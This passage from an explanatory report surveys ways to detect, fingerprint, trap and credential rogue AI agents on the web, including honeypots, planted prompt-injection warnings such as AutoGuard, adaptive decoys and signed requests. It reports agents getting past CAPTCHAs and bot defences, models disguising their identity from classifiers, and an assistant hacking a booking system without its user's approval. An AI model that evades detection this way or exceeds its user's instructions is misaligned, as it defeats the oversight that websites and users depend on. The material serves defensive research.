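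Detecting agents by behaviour also has a weakness, because the behaviour depends on the pages. Four of the six agents skipped the last test page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's inputs included which pages each visitor had opened. A shop or a bank would therefore have to collect examples on its own site.

Behaviour also takes time to observe. After three requests, the combined classifier of Kang and colleagues had an F1 score of just over 0.6. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of the share of a visitor type's visits that the classifier finds and the share of its identifications that are right. That score is well above guessing but too low to justify turning people away. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a page with nothing sensitive on it in front of the content, so that the site can observe visitors before deciding whether to let them in.

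Commercial defences did worse than the research classifiers. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site. Their classifier, which relied mainly on typing, scrolling and mouse movement, detected all seven, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one. Fayolle and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free bot-blocking service let through even the most basic download tools, apparently because the visits came from a university's IP addresses.

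CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software, no longer reliably keep out machines either. In the same study, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome both got past every defence, including a CAPTCHA, when they used the Sonnet 4.5 model. The researchers could still recognise these agents from their fingerprints.

### New agents and disguised agents

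Both studies tested their classifiers on fresh visits by agents that were also in the training data, so they don't show how well the classifiers would recognise a new product or an updated version of an old one. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse over time unless someone keeps retraining it. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during their four-month study.

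The evidence on disguise is mixed. Some products have a "stealth" mode that is supposed to make them harder to detect, but Fayolle and colleagues found that it often had the opposite effect. The cloud version of Browser Use failed one of seven individual defences in its normal mode and three in stealth mode. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, detection stayed at 100 per cent through five increasingly strong levels of disguise, though the test covered only one company's model and one automation tool. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person at every layer would be expensive, but leave testing this to future work.

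These results are encouraging for defenders, but they cover only the disguises that researchers or product makers tried. A criminal can keep adjusting an agent until it gets through, and the website will probably record only the failed attempts.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

A website or a victim may also want to know which model an agent uses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assume the site already knows that the visitor is an agent. They ran 14 models in the same harness on 1,050 tasks and recorded every click, scroll and key press. The tasks involved answering questions from Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon.

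The classifier's best-known score, an F1 of 96 per cent, is for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. The average over all 14 models was between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the set of tasks, which is far better than the roughly 7 per cent expected from guessing. The most useful clue was tempo, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. The classifier needed a fairly long visit, with an average F1 of 27 per cent after 10 recorded events and 72 per cent after 100.

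Changing the website or the harness lowered the classifier's scores far more than changing the task. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored 26 to 30 per cent. When it had to choose among six models in an unfamiliar harness, it scored 10 to 21 per cent, while guessing would score about 17. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. The fingerprint is therefore specific to a model in a particular harness, and if a criminal writes a new harness, an agent running in it will have no fingerprint on record.

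The classifier was also poor at detecting when a model was missing from its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of models in the training data from those left out. Most models scored above 0.6 and the best reached 0.84, but Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest to identify when it was in the training data, scored as low as 0.38.

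In one experiment with four models, the classifier's F1 score fell from 92 to 44 per cent when the researchers altered the agents' behaviour to hide which model they were using. Retraining the classifier on the altered behaviour raised the score to 96 per cent. This took about three seconds once the visits had been collected, so collecting examples is the harder part. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a company handling traffic for many websites is better placed to do that than a single site.

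Lugoloobi and colleagues present their results mainly as a danger to people who use agents. If the operator of a hostile website knows which model is visiting, they can choose an attack that works on that model and show harmless pages to everyone else.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had 15 models attack decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract intruders, and tried to identify each model and its harness from what the agent sent. On two of the decoys, they identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs. The result held when they tested on a harness or a type of attack left out of the training data.

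That score depends heavily on agents giving their model's real name. Most did so on the two decoys that required a name, and this alone identified the model in 88 to 90 per cent of those runs. A classifier that used only the agents' writing style was right 45 to 54 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 41 and 51 per cent with an unfamiliar harness, and between 36 and 54 per cent with an unfamiliar type of attack. Every model tested was also in the training data, and the style classifier can choose only among models whose writing it has samples of.

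Six models were told to hide their identity and mostly did so, which cut the combined method's accuracy to 8 per cent. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. Pasquini and colleagues then revised the combined method to rely less on the name a model gave, which raised its accuracy to 79 per cent. They devised the revision after seeing the results, so it may be less accurate on the next model that hides its identity.

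They also identified the harness in 92 per cent of runs, in a test with a separate decoy and four harnesses. They ran one of these harnesses, Claude Code, with only one model, so they could not separate the harness's effect from the model's.

Identifying the model is most useful when only its developer runs it, because the victim then knows which company to ask for records. If the model has open weights, thousands of people could be running it. A fingerprint might have pointed Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but some of the agents there were research models, which an outsider's database would probably not have included.

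### What a network operator can infer

Even when traffic is encrypted, a network operator can see the timing and size of each packet. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this reveals about people who use AI agents over the internet. They examined traffic between the user and the agent, whereas in the other studies the observer was a website.

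An agent's traffic follows a recognisable pattern that depends on what it is doing. Making an image, for instance, produces a short text description, then a wait, then a large burst of data, while plain conversation produces a more even flow. A classifier used packet counts and sizes over time to identify which of five kinds of activity was under way, with 94 per cent accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents the person was using, with an F1 of 0.87. When the test included agents that the classifier had not been trained on, the median F1 for the 50 known agents stayed above 0.80.

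A network operator could presumably look for a similar rhythm in traffic between a rogue agent's harness and its model provider, but nobody in this study tried that. The 50 agents were specialised assistants for ordinary users, and the traffic of a criminal's own harness would not be among the known patterns. An agent's operator can also disguise its traffic, for example with dummy packets, and Zhang and colleagues regard a full test of such measures as an open problem.

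The same method exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who regularly uses a medical diagnosis agent is probably a doctor or a patient. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and tried to guess each user's group from the agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses for 74 per cent of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 59 per cent across all occupations. In a test on 49 real users, the top three guesses included the right group for 69 per cent. If the groups were equal in size, three random guesses would include the right one a quarter of the time.

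An operator searching for rogue agents this way would have to analyse everyone's traffic, because it would not know in advance which customers to watch. It would build up a record of its customers' work, and perhaps their health, while finding only a few leads. Websites face a milder version of this privacy problem, because the traits that identify an agent can also identify a person. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people which found that a user loses 78 to 85 per cent of their anonymity within the first minute of browsing.

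### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if agents are rare. A hypothetical website gets 1,000,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from unlabelled agents. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Each day it flags 990 agent visits and 9,990 other visits, so about 91 per cent of its alarms are false.

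The detector raises 990 correct alarms a day. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 visits, which adds 9,990 false alarms. About 9 per cent of the 10,980 daily alarms are therefore correct.

Catching the last ten agents would hardly change the share of alarms that are right. Reducing the rate of false positives, meaning harmless visitors wrongly flagged, would help much more. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, about half the alarms would be right, and at 0.01 per cent about nine in ten. The share of visits made by agents matters just as much. If agents made 100,000 of the million visits, 92 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be right. Alarms are therefore more trustworthy in places where ordinary visitors have no reason to go, which is part of the appeal of decoys.

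Most of the published tests are too small to establish such low rates of wrongly flagging people. The full classifier of Kang and colleagues made no mistakes on the 30 people in its test, but a detector that wrongly flags one person in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of doing the same. To rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent with similar confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 varied human visits without a mistake. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* has enough human sessions for that, but its 100 per cent figure is for catching agents, not for avoiding false alarms about people.

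A second check can reduce false alarms. If the illustrative site gave its flagged visitors another check with the same error rates, and the two checks made unrelated mistakes, 91 per cent of the visitors flagged by both would be correctly flagged. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because someone with an unusual browser or software for a disability may well fail both checks, and will keep failing them every day.

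When only 9 per cent of alarms are correct, a site can reasonably ask flagged visitors to log in again, but closing their accounts would be hard to defend.

### Why an agent is not necessarily rogue

These methods test only whether a visitor is an agent, and most agents are probably harmless. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a train ticket, which a railway may welcome. If one in a hundred of the 1,000 agents in the illustration above were rogue, about ten of the day's 10,980 alarms would be for rogue agents, or fewer than one in a thousand.

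A better fingerprint would not fix this, because a rogue agent and a harmless one can be the same product. The assistant that hacked its way into an Australian fitness class was doing a job that agents routinely do legitimately. Even perfect identification of its model and harness would not have shown whether its user had approved the hacking. A fingerprint also does not show whether a person directed the agent, since a criminal and a careless developer can use the same software.

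A missing label is also weak evidence that an agent is hostile. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can verify what it is, but most agent products do not identify themselves by default. Sites that treated every unlabelled agent as hostile would mostly be punishing ordinary customers for their software maker's choices.

The visitor's actions are better evidence. Guessing passwords, probing for flaws and opening other people's files are warning signs whoever is responsible. Recognising that the visitor is an AI agent can then help a security team decide how to respond. For example, the team might expect it to work through the night, or check whether other copies are running from different addresses.

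## Decoys and planted text that expose or halt agents

A honeypot is a computer, web page or file set up to attract intruders. It has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect. Some honeypots are whole fake servers on the open internet. Others are as small as a single fake password, called a canary, that sets off an alarm when someone tries to use it.

Decoys reduce false alarms because honest visitors rarely come across them. The detector in the earlier illustration flagged 10,980 visits a day, of which about ten were by rogue agents. Suppose the same website adds a decoy page that none of its menus link to, and one in 100,000 of its million daily visitors stumbles on it, causing ten false alarms a day. If five of the ten rogue agents also open the page, a third of the alarms are correct, compared with fewer than one in a thousand before. The decoy doesn't detect the other five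 agents.

The value of an alarm also depends on where the decoy is. Automated scripts constantly probe any server on the open internet, so a visitor to a fake one is almost certainly unwelcome but seldom an AI agent. A decoy inside a private system gets far fewer visits. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* suggests adding a fake entry to the settings file that lists the tools of a developer's AI assistant. Only someone already on the developer's machine would find it, so an alarm there deserves an immediate response.

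### Three confirmed agents in 16.6 million interactions

The best-known public attempt to count the AI agents among attackers is a project by Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of AI systems. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe setting up fake servers at ten internet addresses in various countries, some with names that suggested government secrets. They planted instructions addressed to a language model in the servers' welcome messages, files and responses to commands.

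An ordinary script cannot understand such an instruction, so it carries on with its programmed steps. A person can understand it but needs several seconds to read it and type a response. Language-model agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds in the researchers' tests. The project therefore counts a visitor that follows the instructions as a potential agent, and as a confirmed agent if it also responds faster than a person could. Speed alone would not identify an agent, because most scripts are just as fast.

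In roughly its first three months, up to January 2025, the project recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. One visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. The latest count on the project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, runs to December 2025 and lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

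These numbers don't show that AI agents were as rare as one attack in a million. The project misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and a single busy script can account for a large share of the interactions (one address made more than 156,000 attempts). The servers also imitate a common type of login service that mass scripts look for, while a capable agent may be sent after a more valuable target.

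The count is also a year old, and decoys have since recorded more ambitious attacks. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, recorded a 12.7-minute intrusion attempt that an AI agent carried out almost without human help. The decoy posed as a server that offers tools to AI models. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent picked out the fake tool that supplied cloud credentials, tried the credentials within ten seconds, and went on to take 94 actions without a syntax error.

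Amazon also found that attempted attacks on AI software rose by about 800 per cent in six months. That figure counts all such attacks, whether by people or AI agents, so it does not measure how many attackers were agents.

### When agents ignore the bait

A decoy is useful only if the agent touches it, and an agent that has found a real way in may have no reason to. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small open-weight model a fake company system to attack, with several decoys and one genuine leaked key. In both runs with decoys, the agent found the key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

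Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a canary and ran a larger test with another small model. The agent stole the records in all 20 runs when the leak was open and in none of the 20 when it was closed. Adding the canary could not reduce thefts further, but it exposed the agent and cut off its access in 19 of 20 runs. Because closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, companies should prioritize removing exposed keys over planting decoys.

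In a separate trial, the system cut off an attacker about 0.3 seconds after it began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. This was far faster than the response to any of the 2026 incidents because no person had to read the alarm, but it was a single measurement in a laboratory.

Ghifiardi found that honest AI agents, not just intruders, can touch decoys. One agent that already had the correct key came across the canary, used it instead and lost its access. People rarely try a stray password when they have their own, but an agent may treat anything it reads as useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends mild, easily reversed penalties, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the tests.

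### AutoGuard and the model's own refusal

Planted text can also stop an agent. A model receives its user's request and a web page's contents as one stream of text, and it may act on instructions in the page. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. A website's owner can use the same weakness defensively by adding text to the page's code that agents read but browsers do not display.

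*AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent* (Lee and Park, 2025) presents AutoGuard, a system that writes planted text to halt malicious agents. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but a criminal can often avoid a refusal by disguising the request as research or role play. AutoGuard's text is meant to make the model treat what it is doing as unauthorised and harmful, and so refuse to continue.

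AutoGuard finds the wording of its warnings by trial and error. One model drafts a warning and places it on a test page. An agent with a harmful task reads the page, and another model judges whether the agent abandoned the task. The first model rewrites the warning after two failures, and the system moves on to a differently disguised request after three successes.

Lee and Park tested the finished warnings on three tasks: collecting people's personal details, writing divisive comments on political news, and looking for security flaws in a website. Without a warning, the agents almost always went ahead. When GPT-4o was collecting personal details, a plain order to stop worked in about 1 per cent of attempts, a hand-written legal warning in 6 per cent, and AutoGuard in 89 per cent. The table shows how often AutoGuard halted some of the other agents.

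| Agent | Personal details | Divisive comments | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 14% | 94% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The first three rows are models in a simple harness that the researchers built, with 110 attempts at each task. The last row is ChatGPT Agent, a finished product, with ten attempts at each task and no disguised requests. OpenAI had built ChatGPT Agent to be suspicious of instructions in web pages, so it sometimes treated AutoGuard's warning as an attack, paused and asked the user whether to continue. It continued if the user said yes.

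Planted text will work less well as developers get better at making agents ignore instructions from websites, which is a serious problem for the whole approach. Developers have good reason to do this, because otherwise a hostile site could turn an honest person's assistant against them. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such text. The models in the table are also all old by now, so these rates are a poor guide to how well AutoGuard would work against the agents of late 2026.

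Even a model that reads the warning as intended will stop only if it has refusal behaviour for the warning to trigger, and some open-weight models have none. Models also don't always stop when they recognise that their target is real, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.7.

The agent also has to read the planted text. Lee and Park had to move the warning to the site's front page to make sure the Gemini and Llama models reached it. When they moved it from the start to the end of a page's code, the success rate on the security task fell from 83 to 60 per cent. An agent that breaks in through another service may never load the page. The tests also used imitation websites and assumed that the attacker did not know about the warning.

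The warning could also stop agents doing legitimate work. An assistant collecting a university department's public email addresses for a conference invitation does much the same thing as one collecting them for a fraudster, so a warning about collecting personal data could stop both. A website that wants agents to book tickets or buy shoes would have to word its warning narrowly or place it only where customers' agents have no reason to go.

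### Decoys that respond to the agent

More recent systems try to keep the agent busy with false evidence, so they do not depend on the agent refusing to continue. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tested 13 fixed traps, made up of decoys and planted texts, against agents running on four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each agent had three attempts at each of 15 vulnerable web applications. With or without the traps, the agents broke into the application in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. They ignored some traps that were unrelated to what they were trying, and abandoned others after one or two checks.

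AgentSnare instead builds its decoy while the agent explores. If the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the agent has seen. Ordinary software records every invented detail, so a fake password or file is still there if the agent checks again. None of the 60 combinations ended in a real break-in. Half of the agents' actions went into the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims of success rested on fake evidence. An agent designed to spot decoys broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, and none when AgentSnare protected them.

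Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) had much less success with a similar idea in *AgentTrap*. Their system responds to the agent with increasingly tempting signs of a weakness. They tested it on eight publicly available attack agents, each with two models. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 with AgentTrap. Most of the reduction came from two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models in the test. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, reached the real target every time.

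Differences between the targets may partly explain the gap. AgentTrap's test site had a single flaw that nearly every agent could find, which left little time to divert them, while agents failed about half the time against the applications in the AgentSnare test even without a defence. In both tests the agent could still reach the real flaw, so the defence worked only while the agent pursued the decoy instead.

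Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) remove that choice in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code and plans decoys for the places an intruder is likely to look. Once a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of those places, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. They tested the system against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack agent that criminals have used in real intrusions.

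| Defence | Attacker | Real break-ins without it | Real break-ins with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traps | Four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | Four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight agents | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Isolated copy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Isolated copy | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| Isolated copy, new applications | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

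In about half of the ARTEX runs with decoys, the defence redirected the agent's attack to the copy of the application, where it succeeded. A request that reaches the real application before the router reacts can still do damage. Routing was also easy in the test because every request from the attacker arrived through one known channel. On the public internet, the router would have to recognise the same attacker from one request to the next.

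Decoys also slow attackers down and raise their expenses. Tracebit (2026), a security company that sells decoys, found that a combination of them kept GPT-6 Astra running for 81 minutes instead of 9 and raised the average bill for the model from $5.55 to $21.77. Objectives completed per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1. An extra $16 will not deter a criminal who expects to steal thousands, but the delay could give a defender with someone on call much more time to respond.

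### What the operator loses

Planted text and decoys can end an agent's session or waste its time, but the operator can start another. A criminal whose agent refuses to continue still has the harness and can switch to a different model. The defender gets a record of the agent's commands and the addresses it came from, and perhaps enough of its writing to identify the model.

A few laboratory decoys do reach the operator's accounts or systems. AgentTrap got agents to hand over the key to their model account in nine of 48 runs, and *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes decoys that ran researchers' code inside the attacking agent's environment. Pasquini and colleagues object that compromising the attacker's machine can amount to hacking back, so most defenders cannot rely on such methods.

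Halting a session does more good when the agent is AI-run, because the person responsible for it probably wants it to stop. Lee and Park's test counted it as a failure when ChatGPT Agent paused, asked its user for permission to continue and received it. A criminal would give that permission, but the man in Australia who only wanted a place in a fitness class might have refused if his assistant had asked before hacking the booking system.

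## Asking honest agents to identify themselves

Besides using fingerprints and decoys to help expose agents that do not announce themselves, a website can ask honest agents to prove who they are, then limit or refuse visitors that offer no proof. The proof would be an agent credential, a cryptographically signed statement that identifies the agent making a request and the party responsible for that agent.

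This would leave a rogue agent with fewer honest agents to hide among, but it could still hide among people. In the earlier illustration, a website's detector raised 10,980 alarms a day. Suppose 900 of the site's 990 honest agents now carry credentials and the site stops examining them. The detector still raises 10,089 alarms a day. Nearly all are for people it wrongly flags, and about ten are for rogue agents, as before. Credentials help more on pages that people rarely use, such as a checkout built for agents, where a site can refuse every visitor without a credential. To do the same, an ordinary website would also need some way of recognising people.

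### Rules and names that depend on honesty

Websites can already ask bots to avoid certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but obeying it is voluntary. Fayolle and colleagues note that many crawlers that collect data for language models follow it, while agents that operate a browser often do not.

Visitors also give a name in the User-Agent header of each request, but any program can copy another's name. Even an honest agent may have a reason not to use its own. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, notes that an agent driving a copy of Chrome may need to present itself as Chrome so that pages display correctly.

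Some companies publish the IP addresses that their agents use. These are harder to fake, but they often belong to a cloud company that shares them between customers and reassigns them over time. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says that a list of approved addresses is out of date a week after someone writes it. An agent could instead agree a password with each website, but its operator would need a separate arrangement with every site the agent might visit.

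### How a website checks a signature

Meunier and Major's draft is the main document of Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In this method, an agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

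Suppose a travel company's agent wants a timetable from a railway's website.

1. The company publishes its public key at a standard location on its own web domain.
2. The agent's software writes the request and adds three headers. One gives the address where the company publishes its keys. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the key that made it, and when it was made and expires. The third holds the signature itself.
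3. The railway's website, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The website applies its own rule for the travel company. It might allow the request, refuse it, or limit the agent to ten pages a minute.

The website can't rely on the address in the first header until it has fetched the key. Anyone can give a famous company's address, but the key at that address won't match a signature made with someone else's private key. The website also has to remember which address each key came from. Otherwise it might check an impostor's signature against the impostor's own key, stored from an earlier visit, and attribute the request to the famous company.

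The signature must cover the domain of the website the agent is visiting, so the railway could not reuse it to pose as the agent on another site. The travel company can replace its key without introducing itself again, because websites recognise it by its address. If that address doesn't respond, Meunier and Major advise websites to treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, since an operator's server can fail for innocent reasons.

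### Who had adopted signatures by late 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group's charter that October. The charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for submitting a finished specification. The group fell well behind and took up Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft is not yet a standard.

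Companies began using signatures long before that. Most of the entries in this table come from Rijo's September 2026 account. The Meta entry comes from *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

| Company | Use of signed requests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's agent signs its requests |
| Google | Signs some of its agent's requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents |
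| Meta | Began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October |
| Cloudflare | Checks signatures for the websites on its network |
| Visa and Mastercard | Built schemes for purchases by agents on the same method |

Adoption is more limited than the list of names suggests. Few of Meta's requests are signed so far, and Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP address checks.

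A signature also identifies the company that runs an agent, not the customer it is working for. Amazon signs with a key that belongs to its service, although it plans separate keys for customers. According to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), websites deal with intermediaries and cannot see the millions of people behind them. A site that wants to stop one abusive customer may have to block everyone who uses the same agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now use a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent, to act against that account alone. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, but its members are unnamed.

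### What a fuller ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a more informative credential. Each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would have an ID that anyone dealing with it could use to look up information about it. Chan and colleagues compare this to aircraft, where an ID identifies one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. An agent's ID could show whether the system has a safety certificate, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down. The paper sketches how deployers, the companies that offer AI systems to users, could implement IDs. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for systems that can do a lot of damage, such as those that make payments or contact people.

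In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of colleagues include IDs in a larger set of tools. One would tie an agent's actions to a person or company legally responsible for them. Others would let people report incidents involving agents and undo some of the agents' actions. The records Tang and Saadé propose would also show how permission passed from one agent to another.

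An ID would probably have helped most with the Australian assistant that hacked a fitness class's booking system. The assistant was working for an ordinary customer, so its ID could have led the gym to someone willing to stop it. An ID might also have helped with the agents on DSE wiki. OpenAI apparently meant them to read the web, so their requests could have carried its signature, and the site's administrator could have contacted the company in June instead of deleting pages one by one. IDs would have helped least at Hugging Face. The agents there were not supposed to be on the internet at all, and they worked from someone else's machine, so they would probably have arrived without an ID.

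An ID is also only as reliable as its issuer. Someone who runs an open-weight model is their own deployer, so they could issue an ID containing false information. An independent issuer could check the operator's identity first, but that would cost money and could exclude hobbyists along with criminals.

### Cancelling a credential

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, which means canceling it before it expires. If someone steals a company's private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its domain, but other websites will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public key. The sample key file in Meunier and Major's draft lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours. With that setting, a stolen key could work for up to a day after the company removed the public key.

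A website can protect itself faster by blocking the company's address. But the protocol gives it no way to warn other sites, and the working group's charter rules out tracking bots' reputations. So a hundred websites might each have to discover the same rogue agent, unless a company that protects many websites blocks it for all of them.

An outside issuer of IDs could publish a list of cancelled ones. If websites checked the list at every request, a cancellation would take effect at once, but the issuer would learn which sites each agent visited, and a fault at the issuer could lock out honest agents. Websites that kept their own copies of the list would avoid both problems, but cancellations would take longer to reach them. Tang and Saadé want an agent's permissions to depend on its observed behaviour, so that someone can withdraw them when the risk rises. Cancelling an agent's ID or withdrawing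 its permissions doesn't stop it from running, and it can still use sites that admit visitors without credentials.

### Credentials for people

Refusing visitors without credentials would be easier if people could prove that they are people. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, and then gives them one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two sites cannot discover that they share a visitor by comparing records.

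Because each person gets only one credential from an issuer, a website can limit each person to one account, and someone it bans cannot easily come back under a new name. This would seriously hinder a criminal who needs a thousand accounts, but it would do little to stop one who needs a single account, because criminals can get credentials too.

The credential also doesn't show who is using it. Its holder could lend it, sell it or let an agent use it. Adler and colleagues regard some of this as desirable, because an assistant could then show that it acts for a real person. But an agent that exceeds its instructions while working in its user's browser might also benefit from the user's credential. And if websites came to expect such credentials, anyone unable or unwilling to get one would be treated like a bot.

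Collins (2026) reports in *Keeping the internet authentic* that Cloudflare and browser makers are already working together on a related protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and AI agents.

### Rogue agents and stolen signatures

Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and they do not claim that it stops other agents. A criminal's agent can leave its requests unsigned. It can also sign them under a new identity and later abandon it, which the protocol does not try to prevent. A cautious website would trust an unknown signer no more than a visitor that does not sign its requests.

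An agent could also use an honest operator's credentials. OpenAI's test agents obtained hundreds of the company's stored secrets, so a rogue agent might plausibly find a private key. A copied signature is less dangerous than a stolen key because it works on only one website and expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because, Rijo reports, it does not check whether someone has used a signature before.

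Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, told another IETF group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the method might not be secure enough for identifying bots. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which should make a copied signature useless on any other connection.

Even a genuine signature does not show that a request is harmless or that the user approved it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity systems will show who a visitor is but not whether a site should admit it. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends that before any action with serious consequences, the service check that the customer's permission covers the action and has not expired. The briefing also recommends that the service set its own safeguards, such as a spending cap or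 a fresh request for confirmation. These safeguards protect the service against a hijacked agent, which won't keep to its permission. They also work when an agent operates the customer's own browser and looks just like the customer.

A website can learn even less from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a site can't infer from a missing signature that the sender is automated, human or trying to hide. If nearly all honest agents signed their requests, a missing signature would be stronger evidence that the sender was trying to hide, but only if the site already knew that the sender was an agent.

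Signatures should help more against AI-run agents than human-run ones. When an AI-run agent belongs to a product that signs its requests, the victim can immediately tell which company to contact. This could remove much of the delay in attribution, provided that the agent keeps sending its requests through the software that signs them. Criminals gain nothing by signing truthfully, so signatures help against human-run agents mostly indirectly, by letting websites spend less time examining honest agents and look more closely at the remaining visitors.

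### Anonymity and the power of gatekeepers

Many of the objections to Web Bot Auth come from inside the IETF. When the working group met in Montréal in November 2025, participants disagreed so much that the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to the question of what problem the group was trying to solve (IETF, 2025). Eric Rescorla argued that the internet is for users and that anonymous browsing is worth protecting. He wanted the group to ask how to protect websites from heavy traffic rather than how to tell one bot from another.

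Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Noble (2026) wrote *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The paper defends automated access to public information because journalists, researchers and watchdogs use such access to report the news and find security flaws.

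Other engineers worried about who would benefit. Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour, and expected commercial operators to cope but independent ones with little money to struggle. Mark Nottingham saw a risk that a few bots would dominate because reputation builds up over time. Gillmor argued that if the contest between websites and hidden bots continues anyway, the main effect of identification could be easier access for well-resourced companies.

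Thibault Meunier replied that he also wanted bots to get fair access to the internet. His draft with Major answers some of the objections. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key without asking permission, and the key can represent a company or a role instead of a person. Signing is optional, so an agent can remain anonymous. John Levine compared the situation to email, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades of work on spam.

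The reply that signing is optional is the weakest of these. Credentials help against rogue agents only if websites treat visitors without them more harshly, and if enough websites do so, honest operators will have to sign. The draft leaves each website to decide whether to treat unsigned visitors more harshly.

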